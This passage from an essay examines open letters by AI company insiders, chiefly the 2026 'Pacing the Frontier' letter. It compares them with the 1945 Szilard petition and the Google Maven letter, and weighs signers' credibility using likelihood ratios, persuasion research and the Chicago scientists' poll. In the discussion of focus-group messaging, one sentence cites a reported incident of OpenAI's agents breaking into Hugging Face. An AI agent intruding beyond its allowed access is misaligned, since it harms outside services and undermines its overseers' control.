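The AI Daily Brief objected to open letters as a form, because they draw their power from showing off who signed them. Samira Khan accused the signers of signalling moral superiority without understanding the problem or acting on it. Employees may also feel pressure to conform when executives sign, since an ambitious employee can see the boss's name on the list. No signer has publicly described such pressure. It cannot have been very strong at Anthropic, where about nine in ten employees did not sign, by a count that Mowshowitz reproduced.

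### Washington afterwards

The White House was already arguing about AI rules before the letter. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks persuaded Trump in May to scrap an executive order that would have required an extended government review of AI models. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, then persuaded him to sign a slimmer version. They and other officials kept meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails.

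That version, signed in June, set a 1 August deadline for a framework for testing AI models. On 4 August the administration met the leading AI companies to settle how it would treat their most advanced models, and it kept the resulting rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The meeting came a week after the letter, but the deadline was set before the letter.

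The signers' phrase about pacing the frontier spread in September. On the 10th the Center for American Progress, a think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay Sacks objected to. Trump, responding to the wider debate, wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

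Company leaders were also lobbying on the other side, with better access to the president. Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, raised concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the plan stalled. The regulator might have become one of the tools the signers wanted.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the Treasury, analysed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, wording that no one can enforce. They used "will" only to promise regular meetings to establish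 standards. Martin found nothing in the accord that would change the commercial incentive to keep testing more capable models. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The companies that signed the accord met US officials on 3 December and agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Competent auditors could provide some of the information that a future pacing scheme would need. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the arrangement gives nobody the power to slow all the companies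 together.

The closest match to the request is the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These are early governance tools and the effort is international, but pacing is not among the stated aims. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump still opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

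That month, the White House also asked staff at the federal centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This may make pacing harder, because a rival company or a foreign government would have less reason to trust findings from a centre that answers to the president's staff.

No published account attributes these decisions to the letter. The June order, the daily meetings and the alarm over the breach all came before it. The day after the letter was published, Altman said he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so OpenAI did not need a petition to raise the subject.

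Another cause appeared in November, when the Democrats won the midterm elections. The White House then cancelled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). The Democrats take the majority in Congress in January, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that an industry group was already asking them for national rules. If Congress acts in 2027, the voters will probably deserve more credit than the signers.

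The letter plausibly had a smaller effect on the public argument. It gave people a shared word for preparing to slow down, even if they disagreed about whether to do so, and Amodei used that word when he went further in September. Even this effect is uncertain, because Anthropic had been making a similar case since June and might have used another word without the letter.

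## Does insider standing make a warning more believable?

Insider standing should make a warning more believable if the signers know relevant things that outsiders do not and signing goes against their interests. In experiments, people tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. But a signature is better evidence that the signer is sincere than that the signer is right, and ten signatures seldom provide ten times as much evidence as one. No published experiment seems to have tested how the public responds to warnings from AI company staff.

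### The parts of insider standing

A signer knows private facts if they have seen a contract, test result or plan that outsiders cannot see. This knowledge becomes outdated after they leave. Kokotajlo, for example, could not have had firsthand knowledge of a model that OpenAI trained after he left.

Technical knowledge lets a signer judge what such facts mean. It lasts longer, but many outsiders have it too, including the three computer scientists who endorsed the 2024 letter.

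Signers speak against their own interest when they would lose something if people acted on the warning. A Google engineer who asks Google to drop a contract is asking their employer to give up revenue. The personal risk of signing is separate, because it depends on what happens to people who sign, whatever the letter asks for. Workers who strike for higher pay risk their jobs, but they are arguing for their own interest. An employee whose chief executive has signed the same letter may be arguing against the value of their own shares at almost no personal risk.

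| Letter | Private facts | Technical knowledge | Against the signers' interest? | Price of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Very strong: only people on the project knew about the bomb | Strong on the bomb, weak on Japan and diplomacy | Partly: they opposed a use of their own work but had no money at stake | Szilard expected only displeasure |
| Google letter on Project Maven, 2018 | Weak for most: few of the thousands can have worked on Maven | Strong on software | Yes in the short run, though they argued that leaving would protect the brand | Apparently low |
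| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | Claimed but not disclosed | Strong | Yes: at least one had most of his wealth in OpenAI equity | High enough that six withheld their names |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Very strong for senior researchers, weak for recruiters; none disclosed | Strong for most | Unclear: a slowdown could cost the companies money, but the rules might also protect them | Low where the employer supported the letter |

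None of the four letters is strong in every column. The chief scientists who signed in 2026 were the best informed but risked the least. The OpenAI staff who signed in 2024 while still working there seem to have risked the most, but they did not say what they knew.

### What one signature is worth

An insider's signature is evidence of danger only if insiders are more likely to sign when there is danger than when there is none. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If insiders are equally likely to sign in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the signature gives a reader no reason to change their estimate of the danger.

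An invented example shows how the ratio works. Of 1,000 secret programs, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so before anyone speaks, a given program has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each program has one insider, who is asked to sign a warning.

Suppose first that signing does the insider no harm. The insider signs with probability 0.6 if the program is dangerous and with probability 0.2 if it is safe, perhaps because they are mistaken or want to please a friend. Then insiders sign in 60 of the 100 dangerous programs and 180 of the 900 safe ones. A reader who sees a signature should put the chance of danger at 60 out of 240, or 25%.

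Now suppose that insiders may lose their jobs for signing. The probability of signing falls by a factor of ten in the safe programs, from 0.2 to 0.02, but only by half in the dangerous ones, from 0.6 to 0.3. Thirty insiders sign in the dangerous programs and 18 in the safe ones, so one signature now raises the chance of danger to 30 out of 48, or 62.5%.

| What the reader sees | Dangerous programs | Safe programs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger |
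|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signature, when signing is free | 60 | 180 | 3 | 25% |
| Silence, when signing is free | 40 | 720 | 0.5 | about 5% |
| A signature, when signing is costly | 30 | 18 | 15 | 62.5% |
| Silence, when signing is costly | 70 | 882 | about 0.7 | about 7% |

An insider's silence is also less informative when signing is risky. Silence lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 5% if signing is safe, but only to about 7% if it is risky, because most insiders would then stay silent whether or not there was danger. The absence of signatures from current employees of Anthropic, Meta and xAI in 2024 was therefore little reason for comfort.

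The signature is such strong evidence in the risky case because it is a costly signal, an act few people would risk unless they meant it. But the example also assumes that the risk deters people with weak evidence more than people with strong evidence. That may not be true, since someone who is sincerely wrong may be just as willing to lose their job as someone who is right. If the risk deterred half of the signers in both groups, the probabilities of signing would be 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio would still be 3, and a risky signature would be exactly as strong evidence as a risk-free one.

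Knowing that signers gave something up by signing is most useful for ruling out insincere ones, such as people who sign to fit in. Whether the sincere ones are right depends on what they have seen and how well they understand it. Szilard's 70 signers had excellent access and knowledge, so they could have deserved belief about the bomb even if they had given up nothing.

The result also depends on how likely the reader already thought the danger was. Someone who put the chance at 1% should raise it to about 13% after seeing one signature from a person with something to lose by signing, while someone who started at 50% should go to about 94%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same letter, even though they would still disagree.

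### Ten signers who share one source

If ten insiders sign and each has investigated the danger independently, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. When signing carries no penalty, ten ratios of 3 multiply to about 59,000, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to more than 99.9%.

But suppose all ten have read the same alarming memo by a colleague, and each would sign only because of the memo. Then either all of them sign or none do, so the chance that all ten sign is the same as the chance that one does, 0.6 if there is danger and 0.2 if there is not. The ratio for the whole letter is still 3, and the reader should put the chance of danger at 25%. If nine of them rely on the memo and the tenth has run a separate test, the ratio is 9 and the chance of danger rises to 50%, with the whole increase coming from the tenth signer.

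Ordinary readers seem to sense this. A Macmillan social psychology textbook describes research by Goethals and Nelson (1973) on when agreement makes people more confident. People were influenced more by others like themselves on matters of taste, but more by people unlike themselves on matters of fact, where similar people might have picked up the same faulty information.

Most of the Google signers of 2018 probably learnt of Project Maven from the same internal discussion and news story. Their number was therefore poor evidence of what the software could do, though it was excellent evidence of what Google's staff thought. The Chicago signers of 1945 worked in one laboratory, but many of them knew the physics first-hand.

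The 2026 letter looks better on this test because its signers came from nearly a dozen firms that keep their results from one another. An OpenAI researcher and an Anthropic researcher who both expect AI to automate AI research may well have reached that view through different private experiments. But AI researchers also change employers often, read the same papers and argue on the same forums. The more than 1,100 signatures might represent a few dozen separate judgements, or fewer. Readers cannot work out the number from the list because the letter does not include the basis for any signer's opinion.

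### Experiments on speaking against one's interest

Psychologists have studied how a speaker's credibility affects persuasion since the 1950s. Macmillan's textbook describes an experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951), in which participants read, for example, that shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Half thought the article came from a medical journal and half from a popular magazine. Participants were more likely to agree when they thought the source was expert. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, concluded that credible sources generally persuade better, but that credibility can reduce persuasion under some conditions.

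Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966; discussed in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*) asked whether a speaker with almost no credibility could gain some by arguing against his own interest. Participants read an argument by either a criminal or a prosecutor for giving the courts either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

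Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) looked at why this happens. Wood described their experiment in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a small town in the American West where a large company was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The description was balanced, so participants began with neutral opinions. They then read a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always sided with the environment.

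The experimenters told some participants that the lawyer had previously worked with industrial interests, and others that he had worked with environmental ones. They also varied the audience for his speech, which was either the company's workers or environmentalists and people who depended on tourism. The lawyer was more persuasive when he took the side that participants would not have expected from his background or his audience.

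Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two reasons for distrust. Listeners may suspect a *reporting bias*, where the speaker knows the truth but does not want to tell it to this audience. For example, participants thought the lawyer was insincere when he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear. Listeners may also suspect a *knowledge bias*, where the speaker is honest but has a distorted view. Participants who knew the lawyer had long worked with environmentalists believed he meant what he said, but did not take this to mean he was right.

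An AI employee who warns against their employer's interests gives readers good reason to dismiss the suspicion of reporting bias (saying something they don't believe), but not of knowledge bias (believing it because of skewed information or experience). A skeptic of AI risk can accept that every signer is honest and still suspect that AI companies attract people who already feared AI and surround them with colleagues who agree. A large personal sacrifice by the signers would not answer that doubt. Evidence from people with different backgrounds would, as would a result the skeptic could check.

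Wood also suspected that speaking against one's interest helps only up to a point. She drew on social judgement theory, which holds that people compare a message with their own opinion and hardly change their minds if the two are too far apart. So she predicted that listeners would call an extreme message biased whoever the speaker was. She tested this with 487 female psychology students, excluding the 120 who were neutral on whether a campus should restrict pornography. The others read interviews with a student called Jim, who opposed their view either tentatively or firmly, and who sounded like someone they either would or would not expect to hold that opinion.

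If her prediction is right, it matters for how petitioners word their warnings. The 2024 signers may have lost some of the credibility they gained by speaking against their interest, because they mentioned human extinction, which many readers found far-fetched. The signers of the milder July 2026 text would have kept more of that credibility, if they had gained as much to begin with.

The effect does not always appear. Wood noted that Koeske and Crano (1968) found that a speaker who said what people expected was slightly less credible than one they had no expectations about, but no less persuasive. She thought that some experimenters might have failed to create the expectation they meant to test.

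Later findings are also mixed. In three studies of American political messages, participants trusted candidates who praised an opponent more than candidates who attacked one, and were more willing to consider voting for them, whichever party the participants preferred. But a direct replication with 1,018 participants did not reproduce a related finding, that experts are more persuasive when they admit uncertainty. Research on what makes speakers believable is too unsettled to justify applying its numbers to an open letter.

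The speakers in these studies were also invented, and Wood's participants read the interviews in about ten minutes, for course credit. She assumed, following Chaiken, that people focus more on who is speaking when they have little at stake in the topic. Someone skimming the news about an open letter is in much the same position, so insider standing probably influences them most. A legislator drafting a law has more reason to study the arguments.

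Any credibility the signers' standing adds may also fade. Macmillan's textbook describes the *sleeper effect*, in which people remember a claim but forget where they heard it. Months later, a reader may remember the claim that AI could soon escape human control but forget whether it came from an engineer or a film. This could matter less for petitions, because most ask someone to act soon.

The textbook also describes an experiment by Walster and Festinger (1962) in which participants overheard a recorded conversation they believed was live. Participants moved closer to the speakers' opinion if they believed the speakers did not know anyone was listening. The Google letter of 2018 had some of this advantage because its signers were writing to their own chief executive, and most of the public saw the text only after it leaked. The signers of 2024 and 2026 were clearly trying to persuade the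 public, so readers had more reason to be wary.

### Does the public believe AI company staff?

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI companies, their executives and scientists, but apparently not about what employees say when they disagree with their company. Judging from the nearest figures, an insider's job could make a warning either more or less believable.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 54% of Americans trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. The 18% who used AI several times a day trusted the chief executives more than Congress, by 44% to 34%.

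An AI researcher who signs a warning has knowledge similar to an independent scientist's but works for a company, as an executive does. These figures cannot show which similarity matters more to the public. The question was also about who should make decisions, and someone might believe an engineer's warning without wanting the engineer to decide anything.

AI scientists do not start with much public trust either. Between 2023 and 2025, Dror Walter and colleagues asked thousands of Americans to rate scientists in different fields on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. AI scientists scored lowest on nearly every measure, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. Walter did not think party politics was the reason, since opinions about AI had not yet divided along party lines. Low trust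 might help AI scientists who warn about their own field, as it helped the criminal who wanted stronger courts, but that is a guess. The opposite is also possible, because people who find a whole profession careless may ignore its warnings too.

In one online experiment, participants read either good or bad news about AI's effects on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. Bad news made them more favourable to regulation, but the messenger made very little difference. Although the experiment did not involve insiders or catastrophic risk, it is a reason not to assume that a speaker's credentials make a warning much more persuasive.

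Other research points the same way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) says that a 2023 statement on AI risk by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, won a great deal of media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings by authority figures increased public interest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which participants rated messages about AI. The first sessions took place on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared and the day after. One argument for safety rules worked with both men and women, conservative and liberal. It began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Including a publicly reported incident seems to have helped the argument.

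Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing the same warning to several thousand people and varying only whether it came from a current employee, a former employee, a chief executive or a university scientist. Adding a line about what the employee stood to lose would also test the effect of personal risk. Until someone does this, the belief that the public gives more weight to warnings from AI insiders rests on older experiments about criminals and mayors.

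### Technical knowledge and political judgement

As Teller remembered it, Oppenheimer thought scientists had no business using their position for political pressure. The core of this objection is sound, because people who knew how to build a bomb did not therefore know whether Japan would surrender, and the president had intelligence about Japan that a chemist in Chicago did not.

The objection that the scientists were not qualified in diplomacy is weaker against the 1945 petition, because the petitioners made no forecast about Japan and left the final decision to Truman. It would also apply to the four physicists on the Scientific Panel, who were no better qualified.

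Szilard gave a different answer in his covering letter, where he described his colleagues only as "a sample of the population". On this view, the signers spoke for citizens who could not be told about the bomb, and a purely moral petition did not rely on their expertise. This was a good argument in July 1945, although physicists and chemists were hardly a representative sample. It no longer applied once the public knew about the bomb, and it does little for the signers of 2018 or 2026, because by then anyone could read about drones or AI in the news.

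Insiders' warnings deserve extra weight on matters they know from their work. Google's engineers were well placed to warn that software for labeling objects in drone video could later help choose targets, but they had no special knowledge of whether the United States should use drones. The signers of July 2026 were the best available judges of how close AI was to automating AI research, but not of whether China would keep an agreement to slow down.

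Insiders can state their moral views and stay credible on the technical points. Hicks and Lobato repeated an experiment by Elliott and colleagues that tested whether scientists lose trust when they disclose the values behind their conclusions. They found no loss of trust from disclosure, and scientists who said they valued public health may even have gained some. The study was about a chemical's safety, so it applies most directly to an engineer who reports a danger and says why they care.

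### Shares, publicity and grudges

AI staff often own shares in their companies, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, so readers may suspect a financial motive. If they were right, an insider might sign with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not, because talk of danger raises the value of their shares. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.2, and one signature would raise a reader's estimate that the danger is real only from 10% to about 12%.

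However, warning of danger is an odd way to sell a product to the public. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and that fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly. If the warnings are advertising, they are more likely aimed at investors, who might take danger as a sign of power and assume that someone else will deal with it.

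The content of a warning helps distinguish the two motives. A company gains some glamour from the statement that its systems may soon do research by themselves, but none from Saunders's testimony that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models. The publicity objection is therefore reasonable against the July 2026 letter and much weaker against Saunders. It does not apply to a secret petition or to the Google staff who wanted less business for Google.

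People judge a speaker's ulterior motive differently depending on whether they already agree with the speaker. PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* reports experiments in which participants knew that an economist had an ulterior motive. They trusted him more if his opinion matched theirs and less if it did not. In another experiment, participants who spotted a laptop seller's motive trusted his pitch more if they already liked the brand. Readers who already fear AI are probably too quick to excuse signers who own shares, while readers who doubt the danger may treat the shares as reason enough to dismiss the warning.

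Former employees may also sign out of resentment, and eight of the thirteen signers of 2024 had left their companies. In the example with costly signing, if resentment raises the probability of signing in a safe program from 0.02 to 0.1, the ratio falls from 15 to 3, and the signature again raises the chance of danger only to 25%.

But the danger may have caused the anger. Someone who objects to a risk, loses the argument and resigns may well resent the company, and that resentment does not make the original objection false. The important question is whether they raised the concern before they fell out with their employer. Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, so on his account the worry came first. To judge the case of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, outsiders would need to see what they had written before the dismissal.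 A grudge against one employer is also a poor explanation for the 2024 letter, which accused no company by name and had signers from two.

### When a letter discloses no facts

None of the 2024 signers described a test or an incident, so readers had to rely on who the signers were. A signature can still be evidence without an explanation, just as other parents can learn something from a doctor who refuses a treatment for their own child but gives no reason. But the lack of detail limits how much readers should rely on the letter, because nobody can check whether the signers misread what they saw.

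How much insider standing helps depends on the claim. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* claims that AI poses grave risks and that AI companies hold important private information. Insider standing adds little to the claim about risks, which governments and outside experts had already made in public. It adds much more to the claim about private information, because staff can confirm that the information exists without revealing it. A reader could reasonably believe the signers about the secrecy and remain undecided about the danger.

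The same distinction makes the 2026 letter harder to assess. Private evidence matters a great deal for its central claim, that AI research might soon be automated. The companies had published some figures, but the letter added none. The chief scientists who signed it could have made it much more credible by including one result that outsiders could examine.

Letters without facts also lose value as they become common. Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* quotes Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who had declined, out of something like fatigue, to sign several letters she agreed with. She said that large groups tend to produce vague language because the signers disagree, though she did not find the 2024 letter especially vague. Andrew Brodsky, who studies workplace communication at the University of Texas, said that many letters go unnoticed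 because people have limited attention.

Frequent petitions become weaker evidence as well as tiring readers. When signing becomes ordinary for AI staff, more of them will sign even when there is no new danger, and readers will learn less from each signature. The first signers to describe something outsiders can check will avoid this problem.

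## Do the signers speak for their colleagues?

The number of signatures on a petition seldom shows how many of the signers' colleagues agree with it. The 1945 Szilard petition allows a rare check, because the Met Lab held a secret ballot on the use of the bomb in the same month. Most voters shared the signers' unease about using the bomb at once, but the ballot offered different remedies from the petition's. Nobody seems to have published a comparable ballot for the Google and AI letters, most of which were signed by only a small minority of staff.

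### Who had the chance to sign

The Army's secrecy kept most of the project's workers from signing in 1945, and even the scientists who knew about the bomb had little contact with one another. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that John Simpson, a young Met Lab physicist who signed the petition, recalled not knowing that Szilard, Franck and other senior colleagues were already discussing what the bomb would mean. The Army had ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, though they held seminars anyway.

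On 9 August the Oak Ridge newspaper claimed that only a few top scientists, engineers and officers had known what the project was about. Gest, who had signed a petition there, called this a "ridiculous mythology". He is persuasive about the scientists, since at least 67 people at one Oak Ridge laboratory signed a text about the weapon. But he accepted that the ordinary plant workers were mystified.

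A supporter also had to see a copy to sign it. In Chicago, the petition circulated through the laboratory's divisions on nine sheets, which collected between two and fourteen signatures each (Kirstein 2001, *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*). Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about the petition and "thought that was a good idea", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Nobody circulated it at Los Alamos, so her name is not on it.

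Nolan reported that some Google staff had not heard of the 2026 letter against the Pentagon agreement, so their missing signatures are not evidence of what they thought.

### The Chicago poll of July 1945

Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to find out how its scientists wanted the new weapon used. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he took extracts from Compton's letter, marked "Secret", to eight section chiefs in person and asked them to show the questions to some members of their groups. Each voter put the number of the option closest to his choice in an envelope. Daniels counted the votes and had all the extracts destroyed.

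The ballot offered five options:

| What should the United States do with the weapon? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way that is "from the military point of view most effective" in making Japan surrender quickly, at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed opportunity to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
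| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon's effectiveness in public | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

Compton and Daniels published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948. *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, gives wording that it traces to that publication. In the option for immediate military use, this wording omits "human" before "cost", but Daniels's memo and the letter Nichols sent to Groves both include the word. The omission hardly changes the meaning, and the arguments about the poll do not depend on it.

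The date of the poll is less certain. Daniels gave it as "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, places the poll before the first test of the bomb on 16 July. Thursday 12 July would fit both the weekday Daniels gave and the blog's account. If so, the voters did not yet know whether the bomb would work, and Szilard had not finished the final text of his petition.

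Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and estimated that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. His estimate implies that about 225 people were eligible, while JF Ptak Science Books puts the number at about 250.

### Three ways to add the same votes

Nichols gave Groves the figures for immediate military use and for a military demonstration, and claimed that they showed support for "the present plans". In a 1987 book he added the two and concluded that 61% of the scientists had favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* had added the two kinds of demonstration in 1960 and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender before the bomb was used in combat. JF Ptak Science Books added all three options that allowed military use and got 87%.

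All three sums are correct:

- 23 + 69 = 92 votes, or 61%, for some military use in Japan without a demonstration in America first;
- 69 + 39 = 108 votes, or 72%, for a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender;
- 23 + 69 + 39 = 131 votes, or 87%, for military use at some point if Japan did not surrender.

The first two sums both include the 69 people who voted for a military demonstration in Japan, so the dispute is about what those people meant. Kirstein points out that the phrase could suggest a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a full range of targets. If the voters meant the second, Nichols was closer to the truth.

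The ballot makes that unlikely. It distinguished the demonstration from full use and placed a new chance for Japan to surrender between them. Anyone who wanted the most effective attack at once could have voted for it, and only 23 people did. Nichols's 61% is therefore a fair count of those who would drop a bomb on Japan in some form, but not evidence of support for the existing plans, which included no demonstration. His best reply would be that Hiroshima was the demonstration, but a bomb dropped on a city is hard to distinguish from full use, and the second bomb fell on Nagasaki only three days later.

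Compton's own answer was no clearer. When Washington asked on 23 July what he thought, he replied "My vote is with the majority" and said that the bomb should be used, but "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". No single option had won a majority, so he may have meant the 61%, the 72% or the 87%.

Nichols's claim fails even if everyone who did not vote, about a third of the staff, wanted immediate military use. With 75 or so non-voters added, that option would have had 98 supporters out of 225, or 44%. If 250 people were eligible, it would have had 123, or 49%. This calculation covers only the groups that Daniels polled. It also takes the votes at face value, although the section chiefs chose whom to show the questions to and may have favored people they agreed with.

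### What the poll reveals about the petition

None of the poll's five options included publishing the surrender terms, the main request of Szilard's petition, and the petition did not mention a demonstration. A vote for a demonstration was therefore consistent with either signing the petition or refusing to.

The signatures are also hard to reconcile with the vote. Fifty-nine people signed Szilard's stricter first draft, but only 19 voters chose one of the two options that ruled out military use, so some signers must have voted for an option that allowed it or not voted. Kirstein's reading would explain some of the gap, since he takes the exception in the body of the draft to mean that it was never an absolute refusal.

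Kirstein concludes from all the documents that the scientists only modestly questioned the decision to use the bomb. He is right that none of the petitions opposed its use under all circumstances. But "modestly" is too weak a word for the poll, in which 85% of voters chose something other than the most effective military use. A demonstration and a new offer of terms would have required a different plan, and probably a delay, while people were dying in the war every day.

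Nichols also told Groves that "the more informed individuals" had not supported Szilard. The petition's list of signers makes this doubtful, because it includes the director of the biology division and an associate director of the chemistry division as well as junior staff. About a dozen of the 70 signers worked in biology or health, where some staff studied what radiation does to the body. Without a full staff list, nobody can tell whether those fields were over-represented.

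The 70 did not agree among themselves either, and some had signed for nearly opposite reasons. When Szilard handed over the petition, he told Compton that some signers wanted the bomb used early, because a delay might look like an attempt to hide it and make other nations distrustful. Others feared an arms race with Russia unless the United States put off any demonstration until it had decided on its postwar policy.

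The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is similar. Of the 1,171 people it listed shortly after publication, 76 had added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted to slow the race down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote, as a foreign national, that an American-backed effort was vital to "the liberties of the free world". Matthew Rahtz of Google asked for much better coordination and said the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of testing AI systems. All three could support building the tools but might disagree about when to use them.

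### The counter-petition

According to Kirstein, George W. Parker, a chemist, and D. S. Ballantine wrote the Oak Ridge counter-petition that called for using the bomb immediately. They claimed that others shared their feelings, particularly people with "sons and daughters in the foxholes and warships of the Pacific". They predicted that people would get used to atomic bombs, as they had to earlier weapons, until the bomb became an "everyday implement of war".

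On 16 July, the day of the first test, Parker also wrote to Compton. He argued that a victory won with such an impressive weapon would help American diplomats tame Russia, which he thought threatened plans for world security. This argument was more strategic than anything in Szilard's petition, and it relied on the same political judgement that critics said scientists lacked. Ballantine soon became more cautious, and in September 1945 he signed a petition criticizing Groves for telling the public that other countries were unlikely to get the bomb.

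Two people, Parker and Ballantine, were behind the counter-petition, while at least 67 of their colleagues had asked for a demonstration. This does not prove that only two people at the laboratory wanted immediate use. Parker and Ballantine supported what the Army was already planning, and people who are content with a policy have little reason to sign anything. Petitions against a policy therefore tend to outnumber petitions for it, whatever most people think. In Chicago, 23 people voted for the most effective military use, and without the ballot there would be hardly any record of their view.

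### Signatures as a share of staff

A petition's support, measured as the share of staff who signed, depends heavily on whom one counts as staff. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. OpenAI had more than 1,000 employees by the middle of 2024, according to press reports at the time.

| Letter | Signers | Staff | Share |
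|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | 70 | About 225 to 250 people eligible for the Chicago poll | About 30% at most |
| Google letter on Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 85,000 at Alphabet | About 5% |
| Right-to-warn letter, 2024, current OpenAI staff only | 4 | More than 1,000 at OpenAI | Less than 0.4% |
| Google letter against classified work, April 2026 | 600 to about 1,000 | About 190,000 at Alphabet | 0.3% to 0.5% |
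| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026, Anthropic staff only | About one in ten employees, by the count that Mowshowitz reproduced | All of Anthropic | About 10% |

The 1945 share is an upper limit, because some signers, such as a technician and a physicist at Argonne, probably fell outside the group that Daniels polled. The share of Google employees who signed fell about tenfold between 2018 and 2026, but the letters were aimed at different people. The 2026 figure of 0.5% is a share of all Alphabet employees, including sales staff and lawyers. Many of the signers came from DeepMind and the cloud division, so they must have made up a much larger share of the people who build Google's AI. It would be fairer to divide by the number of people who received the letter, but no organizer has published that number.

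A low share of signers is poor evidence that staff disagreed with a letter. Some people never heard of it. Others agreed but feared for their jobs, which probably explains much of OpenAI's tiny share in 2024, since all four signers withheld their names. Still others supported the aim but not the wording, as the 18 signers of the 13 July variant did in 1945.

A high proportion of signers does not prove that they believe in the petition. People sign because a friend asks, because a manager has signed, or because refusing would be noticed. Even an outspoken signer may not want exactly what the letter asks for, as was true of Alex Turner in April 2026. The highest proportion at any AI company came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman. Most of them may well have meant it,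 but the crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares, and anyone who refused to sign would have been in a small, conspicuous minority.

A count of signatures can still show the minimum number of opponents. If 4,000 Google employees signed in 2018, about 4,000 people were willing to oppose Project Maven on record, and their managers had to deal with them whatever the other 81,000 thought. That may matter more than the average opinion to a company that fears resignations or bad publicity, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether people inside the program generally think it is dangerous.

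### Asking a sample instead

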